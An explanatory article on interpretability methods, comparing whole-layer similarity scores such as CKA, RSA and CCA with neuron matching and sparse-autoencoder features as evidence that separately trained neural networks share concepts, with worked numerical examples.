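# Whole-layer similarity scores versus matched neurons and dictionary features as evidence that neural networks share concepts

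## What two networks can have in common

A neural network is a computer model that passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of simple elements called neurons, and training adjusts the weights on the connections between them. Training begins from random weights, so two networks with the same design and training data end up with different weights, even when they give nearly the same answers. They might still have learned some of the same concepts. For example, both might contain something that tracks commas, curved edges, or dogs. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, use two kinds of measurement to find out. One compares two whole layers and returns a single number, called a whole-layer score. The other looks for unit-level matches, where a unit is either a single neuron or a feature extracted by a tool called a sparse autoencoder.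 The two kinds of measurement often give conflicting results for the same pair of networks.

### Activation matrices and the numbering of neurons

Both measurements start with a set of inputs, called the probe set. A researcher shows it to both networks and records how strongly each neuron in a chosen layer responds to each input. This gives one activation matrix per layer, with a row for every input and a column for every neuron. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, write the two matrices as $X$, of size $n \times p_1$, and $Y$, of size $n \times p_2$, and subtract each column's average before comparing them. Each row must represent the same picture or piece of text in both matrices, but the columns don't have to correspond, and the two layers may differ in width.

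Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The copies differ only in their seed, the random number that sets a training run's initial weights and often the order of its data. The medium-sized version has 98,304 neurons, and the probe set was 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), so the table for each model of that size has nearly ten trillion entries.

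*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to read an activation matrix. Each row is the response of the whole population of neurons to one input, and each column is one neuron's activity across all inputs. The whole-layer scores discussed here depend on how the rows relate to one another, while matching neurons means comparing columns.

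It would be convenient if column 5 of one matrix could simply go with column 5 of the other. The reason it can't is visible in the formula for a network with one hidden layer:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j} a_j \, \sigma(w_j^\top x + b_j)$$

Neuron $j$ weighs the input by $w_j$, adds a constant $b_j$, applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$, and passes the result on with outgoing weights $a_j$. The output is a sum over neurons, so swapping two neurons together with their weights and constants changes the parameters but not the function, as described in the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025). A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 such orderings. Training from random weights doesn't systematically favour any of them, so "neuron 5" is only a position in a list. The feed-forward layers of a transformer, the architecture of current language models, have the same form, so their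 neurons can also be reordered without changing the function.

Reordering a layer's neurons is the mildest way to change the layer without changing the network's outputs. Copying a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies also preserves every output, but the neuron's activity now appears twice in the layer, which changes the distances between inputs as represented there. Theiss and colleagues prove that a broad class of these function-preserving changes reduces to adding, duplicating and rescaling neurons' activity. Two networks can therefore give the same output for every input and still have layers that differ by more than the order of their neurons.

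### Features, directions and superposition

Single neurons may also be the wrong things to compare. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In*, an essay on image-recognition networks, that networks consist of "features" and that features correspond to directions. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, such as half of neuron 1 plus twice neuron 9. A single neuron is the special case where only one weight is nonzero.

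A feature is harder to define. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) weigh three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If any function of the input counts, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", which seems wrong. If only properties that people understand count, a protein-folding network that relies on a chemical structure nobody has described yet would have no feature for it. They provisionally define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admit that this is slightly circular. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, prefer to define a feature purely geometrically, as a subspace (a direction, or a flat region that several directions span), and treat its meaning as a separate empirical question.

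Some of the confusion goes away with separate names. An underlying feature is a property of the input that researchers assume a network represents, whether or not any method has found it, and a concept is an underlying feature that a person can describe. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) keeps this pattern in the input apart from the vector that encodes it and from the number that measures how much of it is present. In symbols, the activation of a layer is

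$$a(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, \phi_i$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ in input $x$ and $\phi_i$ is its direction. Two networks could share every $f_i$ and have quite different $\phi_i$.

Features often don't have a neuron to themselves, so comparing networks takes more than matching their neurons. InceptionV1, an image classifier, has a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues looked for a shared property that might explain this and found none, since the neuron responds specifically to whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic. The same network has a fairly clean car detector in one layer, but the next layer spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs.

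Olah and colleagues named this spreading superposition. The network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active feature also registers weakly as several others, which is called interference. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks use superposition despite this interference when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Their networks compress a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions, $h = Wx$, and rebuild it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

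An example with three features and two neurons illustrates this. The table gives the activations of both neurons when one feature is present at strength 1, for three imaginary networks whose neurons may take negative values. Each column is an activation matrix on a probe set of three inputs.

| Feature present | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.71, 0.71) | (1.00, 0.00) |
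| 2 | (−0.50, 0.87) | (−0.97, 0.26) | (−1.00, 0.00) |
| 3 | (−0.50, −0.87) | (0.26, −0.97) | (0.00, 1.00) |

In network A, the three feature directions are 120 degrees apart, and both neurons are polysemantic. The readout for each feature is the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction, passed through ReLU. With feature 1 alone, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns them into the correct readout of 1, 0 and 0. With features 1 and 2 together, the activation is (0.50, 0.87) and the readout is 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the right features appear at half strength. With all three present, they cancel to an activation of (0, 0) and the readout is all zeros, which is why superposition needs sparse features.

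Network B has the same triangle, turned by 45 degrees. Any two of the three inputs lie 1.73 apart in both networks, so a score that depends only on distances cannot distinguish them. Yet neither neuron in B is a copy of a neuron in A, since the strongest correlation between a neuron in one network and a neuron in the other is 0.71, ignoring sign. In networks with thousands of neurons, a rotation can spread one neuron's pattern across so many neurons that none of them correlates noticeably with it.

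Whether it is fair to treat B as a mere relabelling of A depends on the layer. Elhage and colleagues explain that a nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately makes the neuron axes special, and they use the word "neuron" only in such cases. Word embeddings have no such function, and neither does a transformer's residual stream (the running vector that its layers read from and add to). One can apply an invertible transformation there and undo it in the next set of weights without changing what the model computes, so there is no reason to expect axis 5, or any other axis, to mean anything.

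Network C holds the same three features in another arrangement that Elhage and colleagues also analyse. One neuron encodes features 1 and 2 in opposite directions, and the other encodes only feature 3. Each feature can still be read out perfectly on its own. But features 1 and 2 are now 2.00 apart, while the other pairs are 1.41 apart, so A and C differ even when compared by distances. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) describes this as confusing what a system represents with how it encodes it.

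### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition without knowing the features in advance. It is a second, smaller piece of machinery that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, for an activation vector $h$:

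$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{reg}(z)$$

The encoder turns $h$ into a longer list $z$ of non-negative numbers, most of them zero. The decoder adds up the corresponding columns of $W_{dec}$ to produce the approximation $\hat h$. Training lowers the reconstruction error plus, in some versions, a penalty on $z$ weighted by $\alpha$. The original version penalises the sum of the entries of $z$. TopK versions keep the $k$ largest entries and set the rest to zero, and JumpReLU versions learn a threshold for each entry. Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiments use dictionaries of 16,384 entries on one layer of GPT-2 and keep 64 entries at a time.

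Suppose that all decoder directions in a dictionary for network A have length 1. A dictionary whose three entries are A's feature directions rebuilds each row of the table exactly with one active entry, at a penalty of $\alpha$. A dictionary that points along the neuron axes, with one entry for each sign, also rebuilds every row exactly, but it needs two active entries for feature 2, at 0.50 and 0.87, for a penalty of $1.37\alpha$. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the underlying features over the neurons, at least when the features are sparse and the dictionary has about the right size.

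Each entry in the dictionary is a dictionary feature (many papers say "latent"). It has an activation on every input and a decoder direction, and researchers can use either to match features. Two SAEs trained on the same layer of one model share a coordinate system, so their decoder directions can be compared directly. This doesn't work for SAEs on different models, because the same direction can have different meanings in each. For example, (0.71, 0.71) encodes feature 1 in network B and nothing in particular in network A. Researchers then have to compare activations on a shared probe set or first fit a map between the models. Features can't be matched by their number in the dictionary because, as with neurons, the order is arbitrary.

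A dictionary feature also isn't necessarily an underlying feature. Joshi and colleagues point out that SAE training finds a sparse basis with low reconstruction error on its training data, but that this basis need not be unique, even if its entries are interpretable. Two dictionaries may differ because the models differ or because the SAEs divided up the same activations in different ways.

### The universality hypothesis

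Olah and colleagues proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks," where a circuit is a group of features together with the weights that connect them. This was the third of three claims in their essay, all of which they labeled speculative, and they described their evidence for it as anecdotal. The evidence was that detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, had been found in four image networks (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still list the claim, known as universality, among the field's core hypotheses in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

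*Zoom In* also warns that two units can correlate strongly while detecting different features, a problem for every method of matching units. A detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies would correlate strongly on ordinary photographs because dogs have fur. A high correlation between two columns shows only that the two units behave alike on that probe set. Testing whether they detect the same feature requires inputs that have one property without the other, such as a furry rug.

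Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four senses in which networks can share something, which they call forms of universality, and each comes in degrees. Functional universality means that two networks make the same next-token predictions. Algorithmic universality means that they reach their outputs by the same steps; two transformers that both sort lists, for example, may or may not use the same sorting procedure. Representational universality means that networks represent the same information, as would be the case if every language model represented a token's absolute position in the text. Implementation universality means that individual components do the same specialised job in both networks, such as a neuron in each that activates on French text.

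A whole-layer score is evidence about representational universality. It is fairly weak evidence about function because, as the duplicated neurons above show, networks that compute the same function can have many different layer geometries. Matched neurons are evidence of implementation universality. Gurnee and colleagues also count them as a modest form of functional universality, since each neuron is the last node of a subnetwork and the two subnetworks compute the same output. Matched dictionary features are harder to classify. The dictionary isn't a component of the network, so a match is better evidence that both networks represent some property than that they dedicate the same part to it. None of these measurements establishes whether two networks use the same algorithm, because different steps can lead to the same activations.

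Two training runs of one architecture on the same data can get a high whole-layer score even when only a small share of their neurons have a good match in the other run. Networks A and B show that both can be true. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls one criterion of similarity stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. An exact one-to-one match of all neurons, at the same scale, guarantees that all distances between inputs agree, but the distances can agree without a single neuron matching. Matching dictionary features is not stronger than agreement on distances in this sense, because networks A and C would match on all three features and still disagree about the distances.

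## How a whole-layer score is computed and what it ignores

The numbering of neurons is arbitrary, so reordering the neurons, which are the columns of the activation matrix, should not change a whole-layer score. Most scores meet this requirement, and most are also unaffected by larger changes. The changes that leave a score the same are called its invariances, and Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) sort them into groups in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. Rotation, which in this literature includes reflection, keeps all distances and angles between inputs. Uniform rescaling multiplies every activation by the same positive number. An invertible linear map can also stretch some directions more than others or tilt them towards each other, as long as another linear map can undo it. Reordering neurons is a special case of rotation, and rotation and uniform rescaling are special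 cases of invertible linear maps, so a score unaffected by all invertible linear maps is unaffected by the other changes too.

### Linear CKA, step by step

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) begins by subtracting each neuron's average over the probe set, so that a constant offset in a neuron has no effect. The next step stays within one layer. For every pair of inputs, it takes the dot product of the layer's two response vectors. This gives $XX^\top$, a table with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, where a large entry means that the layer responds to those two inputs in a similar way. The other layer gives $YY^\top$, which has the same size even if that layer has a different number of neurons. CKA then multiplies the two tables entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the overall size of each table:

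$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top, YY^\top\rangle}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

The subscript $F$ marks the square root of the sum of all squared entries. In the first form, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers, and it lies between 0 and 1. Kornblith and colleagues show that the second form, which works with columns, has the same value. The matrix $Y^\top X$ contains the dot product of every neuron in one layer with every neuron in the other, and after centering these are covariances up to a constant factor. CKA therefore compares neurons with neurons, but only the sum of the squared comparisons enters the final score.

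Of the three imaginary networks described earlier, A and B hold the same triangle at different angles and have a CKA of 1. A and C hold the same three features in different arrangements. Their numerator is 4.00 and the two sizes are 2.12 and 2.11, so their CKA is 4.00 / (2.12 × 2.11) = 0.89.

Other versions of CKA replace the dot product with a different measure of how similar two inputs are, usually the RBF kernel, $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between the two responses and a small $\sigma$ gives more weight to close pairs. Kornblith and colleagues found that the RBF version gave similar results to the linear version in most of their experiments. The linear formula coincides with the RV coefficient, a statistic from 1976.

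### A layer rotated by 45 degrees

Suppose layer $X$ has two uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, and layer $Y$ is $X$ rotated by 45 degrees. Four inputs are enough to work through this example.

| Input | Layer X | Layer Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| 2 | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) |
| 4 | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |

Each neuron in $X$ has a dot product of 2.83 or −2.83 with each neuron in $Y$. The squares of these four dot products are 8 each, so the numerator of CKA is 32. The denominator is also 32, so CKA is exactly 1. But the correlation between any neuron in $X$ and any neuron in $Y$ is only 0.71 or −0.71, so no neuron has a copy in the other layer.

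If $Y$ had been a plain copy of $X$, two of the dot products would have been 4 and the other two 0, and their squares would also have added up to 32. CKA gives the same value whether one neuron in the other layer accounts for all of a neuron's variance or many neurons each account for a little of it. In a layer of 1,024 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, a rotation can reduce the highest neuron-to-neuron correlation to 0.03 while CKA stays at 1.

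Model merging combines separately trained networks into one, for instance by averaging their weights. It tends to fail unless neurons that do the same job are in the same position. In *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) took five ResNet20 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and reordered their neurons to align the networks with one another. This considerably reduced the Euclidean distance between the networks' activations but left CKA exactly the same, so CKA can't be used to tell which neurons correspond.

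### RSA and the choice of distance

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) came from neuroscience, where researchers have used it to compare brain areas, individuals and species. It computes how far apart each pair of inputs lies within one layer. A probe set of 1,000 inputs gives 499,500 distances. RSA does the same for the other layer and then correlates the two lists.

This description leaves open how to compare inputs and how to compare the two resulting lists, and these choices affect the invariances. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) shows that RSA is invariant to rotation if the measure that compares inputs is, as Euclidean distance is. Some researchers instead use one minus the correlation between two response vectors. This measure subtracts each input's average over the neurons, which a rotation changes, so this kind of RSA is invariant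 to reordering the neurons but not to rotation. The two lists can be compared with an ordinary correlation or with a rank correlation, which uses only the order of their values. Uniform rescaling has no effect in either case.

RSA can't score network A on its three inputs, because all three distances are equal and correlation with a constant list is undefined. Real probe sets don't have this problem, but it shows how RSA differs from CKA, which compares the tables without first subtracting the average distance.

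### Scores that fit one layer to the other

Linear regression measures how much of one layer's variance a weighted combination of the other layer's neurons can reproduce:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_B \lVert X - YB\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}$$

This score depends on which layer predicts the other, because $Y$ may predict $X$ better than $X$ predicts $Y$. An invertible linear change to the predicting layer $Y$ doesn't affect the score, since the fitted weights $B$ can undo it. Stretching the predicted layer $X$ along one direction usually changes the score, because errors along that direction then count for more.

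Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats the layers symmetrically. It finds a weighted combination of neurons in each layer so that the two combinations correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds another pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the smaller layer has no directions left. The score is the average of these correlations or of their squares, and applying an invertible linear map to either layer doesn't change it. A popular variant, SVCCA, first discards the directions with the least variance, usually keeping enough directions to account for 99 percent of the total. Its score is therefore unchanged only by linear maps that leave the retained directions the same.

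Procrustes distance is the distance that remains after one layer is brought as close as possible to the other using only a rotation, $\min_Q \lVert XQ - Y\rVert_F$, so 0 means a perfect match. Without normalization, it depends on the overall scale of the activations. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) describes the usual preparation, which is to center the columns, normalize the activations and pad the narrower layer with zeros if the widths differ.

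Nearest-neighbour overlap compares two layers without fitting a map between them. For each input, it lists the $k$ closest other inputs in each layer, divides the number of inputs on both lists by the number on at least one, and averages the result over all inputs. The score depends only on the order of distances near each input. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) proves that related order-based scores do not change when the whole layer is rotated, uniformly rescaled or shifted, but can change when some directions are stretched more than others.

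The last column of the next table compares layer $X$ from the example above with a copy in which the first neuron's activations are tripled. Every neuron in the copy correlates perfectly with the same neuron in $X$.

| Score | Reordering | Rotation | Uniform rescaling | Any invertible linear map | First neuron tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | no effect | no effect | no effect | changes | 0.78 |
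| RSA (Euclidean, ordinary correlation) | no effect | no effect | no effect | changes | 0.56 |
| RSA (Euclidean, rank correlation) | no effect | no effect | no effect | changes | 0.87 |
| Mean CCA | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect | 1 |
| SVCCA | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect if the same directions remain | 1 |
| Linear regression $R^2$ | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect on the predicting side | 1 |
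| Procrustes distance (layers scaled to size 1) | no effect | no effect | no effect | changes | 0.46 (0 is perfect) |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap ($k=2$) | no effect | no effect | no effect | changes | 1 |

The overlap of 1 is partly luck, because this stretch leaves each input's two nearest neighbours unchanged. If a larger stretch made the first neuron ten times as active as before, that neuron would hold 99.01 percent of the variance, and SVCCA's 99 percent rule would discard the other neuron.

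The CKA score is perfect for the rotated layer, even though no neuron has a copy. Stretching the layer leaves every neuron with a copy but lowers the score to 0.78.

### Whether stretching should count

The researchers who introduced SVCCA argued for ignoring every invertible linear map, since the next layer's weights can undo it.

One of Kornblith and colleagues' two objections is a theorem about wide layers. If a layer has at least as many neurons as the probe set has inputs, and no input's response is a linear combination of the others, then an invertible linear map can turn its activation matrix into that of any other such layer. A score that ignores these maps must therefore give every pair of such layers the same value. Some convolutional networks have layers with more neurons than their training sets have examples, so for those layers, even using the whole training set as the probe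 set would not solve the problem.

Their other objection is that stretching a layer would change what the network goes on to learn, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, learns fastest along directions where its inputs vary most. Networks that start from different seeds also develop similar high-variance directions. So the amount of variance that a layer gives to a property is part of what the networks have in common, and CCA ignores it.

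I think it helps to keep the resulting questions apart.

A high CCA or regression score means that a linear map can recover the information in one layer from the other. A high CKA score also requires that information to account for roughly the same share of the variance in both layers.

### CKA in terms of principal directions

The principal directions of a layer are perpendicular directions in its activation space, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Let $u_X^i$ be the pattern of activity along the $i$-th principal direction of $X$ over the probe set, scaled to length 1, and let $\lambda_X^i$ be its variance up to a constant factor. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite linear CKA as

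$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \lambda_X^i\,\lambda_Y^j\,\langle u_X^i, u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

The squared term measures how well a pattern in one layer agrees with a pattern in the other. The two factors in front of it weight that agreement by the variance along each pattern's direction in its own layer. Removing those factors and changing the denominator to the number of directions gives the mean squared CCA correlation.

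The weights make a large difference. Suppose two layers each have two principal directions, with variances of 100 and 1. If the layers share the large direction and their small directions are unrelated, CKA is 0.9999. If they share only the small direction, CKA is 0.0001. Mean squared CCA is 0.5 in both cases, because half of the directions agree. A concept that accounts for little variance can therefore be present in both layers, or missing from one, with hardly any effect on CKA. A few shared dominant directions can also raise the CKA of layers that otherwise have little in common.

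Unshared variance lowers the score because it enlarges the denominator. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that adding enough irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical layers lowers their linear CKA.

### Finding the same layer in another network

Nobody knows the true similarity of two trained layers, so it is hard to check whether a score is right. Kornblith and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't require knowing it. If two networks have the same architecture and differ only in their random seed, the layer most similar to layer 4 of one network should be layer 4 of the other. The researchers trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and counted how often each score picked the corresponding layer. With nine layers to choose from, guessing would succeed about 11 percent of the time.

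| Score | Corresponding layer found (%) |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 |
| CKA numerator without normalization | 22.2 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 |
| RBF CKA, $\sigma$ at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 of the median distance | 80.6, 99.1, 99.3 |

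Projection-weighted CCA averages the canonical correlations, weighting each by how much of the layer it accounts for. Normalizing the CKA numerator by dividing it by the size of the two tables raises accuracy from 22.2 to 99.3 percent.

Earlier work with SVCCA and with matched subsets of neurons had suggested that the middle layers of separately trained networks have little in common, but CKA indicated that they are similar. It also identified corresponding layers across different architectures and showed that wider networks resemble each other more. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on the related CIFAR-100 had similar early layers but different later ones, and untrained networks scored much lower against trained ones. CKA computed within each class was about as high as CKA over all images, so the scores reflect more than the networks' ability to tell the ten classes apart.

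Linear CKA mostly lost its advantage over CCA when Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten transformer translation models with twelve sublayers each. Every score did far better than chance, but mean squared CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points where they took activations within each sublayer. At the sublayer's output, after the residual addition, CCA found the right sublayer 95.2 percent of the time and linear CKA 73.6 percent. The test measures only whether a score ranks the right layer first, so it doesn't establish that a CKA of 0.9 means two layers share 90 percent of anything.

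Kornblith and colleagues also looked at where the similarity comes from. They took the principal patterns of one network and checked whether the other network's table of dot products, $YY^\top$, scaled and turned them the same way as the first network's own table. It did for the patterns with the most variance, but the shared part had far fewer dimensions than the layers. In the layer just before the class scores, which has 64 neurons, the shared part had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. A high CKA between two such layers is good evidence that they share those ten or so directions, but it is little evidence about the rest.

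### What one score guarantees about another

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove that if linear CKA between two layers is close to 1, then a rotation and a single rescaling bring the layers close together, so Procrustes distance is small. Linear regression must also predict well, because it can choose any linear map, including that one. The result holds only for the inputs in the probe set, unless those inputs determine how the layers behave elsewhere, and it doesn't extend to CKA with nonlinear kernels.

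"Close to 1" has to be taken seriously here. In the general case, their bound on the unexplained variance $1 - R^2$ shrinks only with the square root of $1 - \mathrm{CKA}$. For two layers of equal width, where the predicted layer spreads its variance evenly over all directions, the bound works out to

$$1 - R^2 \le 2\sqrt{1 - \mathrm{CKA}}$$

A CKA of 0.99 then guarantees an $R^2$ of at least 0.80, a CKA of 0.9 guarantees only 0.37, and a CKA of 0.75 or less gives no guarantee. The actual fit may be much better than the bound. Because $R^2$ also weights directions by their variance, a good fit can miss low-variance directions. In the earlier example with variances of 100 and 1, sharing only the direction with variance 100 gives an $R^2$ of 0.99.

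The implication doesn't run the other way. Yamins and Nayebi construct pairs of networks in which each layer predicts the other perfectly while CKA falls towards 0. Both networks compute the same function from the same two neurons, whose activities are uncorrelated and equally variable. One network contains $M$ copies of the first neuron and a single copy of the second. The other has a single copy of the first and $M$ copies of the second. Each network divides the outgoing weights among the copies, as in the earlier example of a duplicated neuron. Regression only has to read off one copy of each neuron, and does so without error. But the variances along the two directions are $M$ and 1 in one layer and 1 and $M$ in the other, which gives

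$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{2M}{M^2 + 1}$$

CKA is 0.80 with two copies, 0.20 with ten, and 0.02 with a hundred, even though every neuron in either network has a perfect partner in the other in every case. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that a low CKA proves little by itself. RSA has a similar weakness, since duplicated neurons can keep it below 1 however well the layers predict each other. The two scores usually rise and fall together because duplication and rescaling change the same weights in both.

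They also propose repairing the score by counting each distinct neuron once, at a standard size, before computing CKA. Under their assumptions, networks that are linearly equivalent at two neighbouring layers then get a CKA of 1. But the repair requires knowing which neurons are redundant, so it loses much of the convenience of computing a score without examining individual neurons.

Their main theorem connects linear prediction to neuron matching more directly. If an exact linear map (plus a constant) relates two networks at one layer before the nonlinearity, and another such map relates them at the next layer, then every neuron the task uses must have a partner in the other network that is the same up to scale. This is because ReLU bends a neuron's response at zero, and no linear map can move or remove that bend. In the rotated example, inputs 3 and 4 both become (0, 0) in layer $Y$ after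 ReLU, while in layer $X$ they remain distinct at (0, 1) and (0, 0). No linear map can then recover $X$ from $Y$, although the two layers were equivalent before ReLU.

The fraction of matched neurons is at least the number of nonlinear neurons the task requires divided by the width of the layer. If a task requires only 50, the theorem guarantees that at least 5 percent of the neurons in a 1,000-neuron layer match. Yamins and Nayebi also prove a version for approximate linear maps, in which the number of unmatched neurons shrinks as the prediction errors at both layers shrink.

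## How single neurons are matched across models

Matching neurons means comparing the columns of two activation matrices. With both columns centered, the usual measure for neuron $i$ in one layer and neuron $j$ in the other is the Pearson correlation over the probe set:

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top y_j}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert y_j\rVert}$$

Neuron matching correlates each neuron in one layer with each neuron in the other, using their activations on the same inputs. Each correlation is the dot product of two neurons' mean-centered activation vectors, divided by the vectors' lengths to remove each neuron's scale. CKA sums squared dot products of this kind into one number, whereas neuron matching keeps the comparisons separate. Two layers of 4,096 neurons each give about 16.8 million correlations. The next step is to decide which neurons count as partners.

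### Three ways to choose partners

The simplest rule pairs every neuron in the first layer with its most correlated neuron in the second, even if several neurons end up with the same partner. Graph theorists call this a semi-matching. Averaging over the $p_1$ neurons of the first layer gives

$$s_{\text{best}}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i} \max_j \rho_{ij}$$

A stricter rule lets each neuron have only one partner. For two layers of width $p$, it looks for the ordering $\pi$ of the second layer's neurons that gives the highest average correlation:

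$$s_{\text{one}}(X,Y) = \max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i} \rho_{i,\pi(i)}$$

Efficient algorithms find the best pairing of neurons exactly, without trying every possible pairing, which would be infeasible for thousands of neurons. If one layer is wider, some of its neurons stay unmatched.

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, proposed a third rule for layers of unequal width. It splits each neuron's partnership among several neurons, using weights $P_{ij}$ that can't be negative:

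$$s_{\text{soft}}(X,Y) = \max_{P}\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\rho_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j P_{ij} = \frac{1}{p_1}, \quad \sum_i P_{ij} = \frac{1}{p_2}$$

Matching neurons between layers of different widths can be treated as an optimal transport problem. If the layers have $p_1$ and $p_2$ neurons, each neuron in the first has weight $1/p_1$ to distribute, and each neuron in the second receives a total weight of $1/p_2$. The best matching distributes the weight to make the weighted average correlation between neurons as high as possible. When the layers have equal widths, splitting a neuron's weight among several partners doesn't improve the score, which equals the average correlation under the best one-to-one matching.

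The next table applies the three rules to examples from the earlier discussion of CKA and to one new case. The new case compares a layer of three uncorrelated neurons with a layer of six, which contains a copy of each of those three, plus three unrelated neurons. All nine neurons have the same variance.

| Pair of layers | Best partner | One-to-one | Soft | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two neurons, and the same layer rotated by 45 degrees | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
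| Two neurons, and the same layer with the first tripled | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Ten copies of one neuron and one of another, and the reverse | 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Three neurons, and six that include them | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

In the third row, the extra copies make no difference under the best-partner rule, but the one-to-one rule leaves no correlated partners after two pairs, so the other nine are joined at a correlation of 0.

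Khosla and Williams criticise the best-partner rule with a case like the one in the last row. Suppose layers $X$ and $Y$ have nothing in common and layer $Z$ contains the neurons of both. Then $X$ and $Y$ each match $Z$ perfectly, which invites the false conclusion that they match each other. Under this rule, a very wide layer tends to look similar to every other layer. The soft score avoids this because the unmatched half of $Z$ lowers the score.

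The best-partner rule has some merit, though, for testing whether networks share concepts. If one network has a comma neuron, it hardly matters whether the other has one or ten. The soft score is better suited to testing whether two layers consist of the same neurons in the same proportions.

All three rules select high correlations from many candidates, so even unrelated layers get a score above zero. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, reduce this bias by choosing partners on one part of the probe set and measuring their correlation on another. A null baseline addresses the bias more directly by running the same search where no specific match exists.

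### Matched filters in image networks

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues made an early attempt to count matching neurons. They trained four AlexNet-based image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, changing only the random initial weights. The networks' accuracies ranged from 58.65 to 58.84 percent. A convolutional layer applies the same detector at every position of the image, so the researchers treated each detector as one neuron and correlated the detectors' activity over both images and positions.

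Correlations between matched neurons in the first layer ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1. For most neurons in that layer, the most correlated partner was also the one-to-one partner. Matches were much rarer in deeper layers.

| Convolutional layer | Neurons | No match above 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17 |
| 2 | 256 | 37 |
| 3 | 384 | 63 |
| 4 | 384 | 92 |
| 5 | 256 | 75 |

Correlation misses some kinds of dependence, so Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures any kind of dependence between two neurons' activity. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same, so the choice of correlation doesn't seem to explain the missing matches.

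When a neuron's best partner differed from its one-to-one partner, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks may use different numbers of neurons for the same function. If one network uses six neurons to represent human faces and the other uses five, one-to-one matching pairs the sixth neuron with an almost unrelated one.

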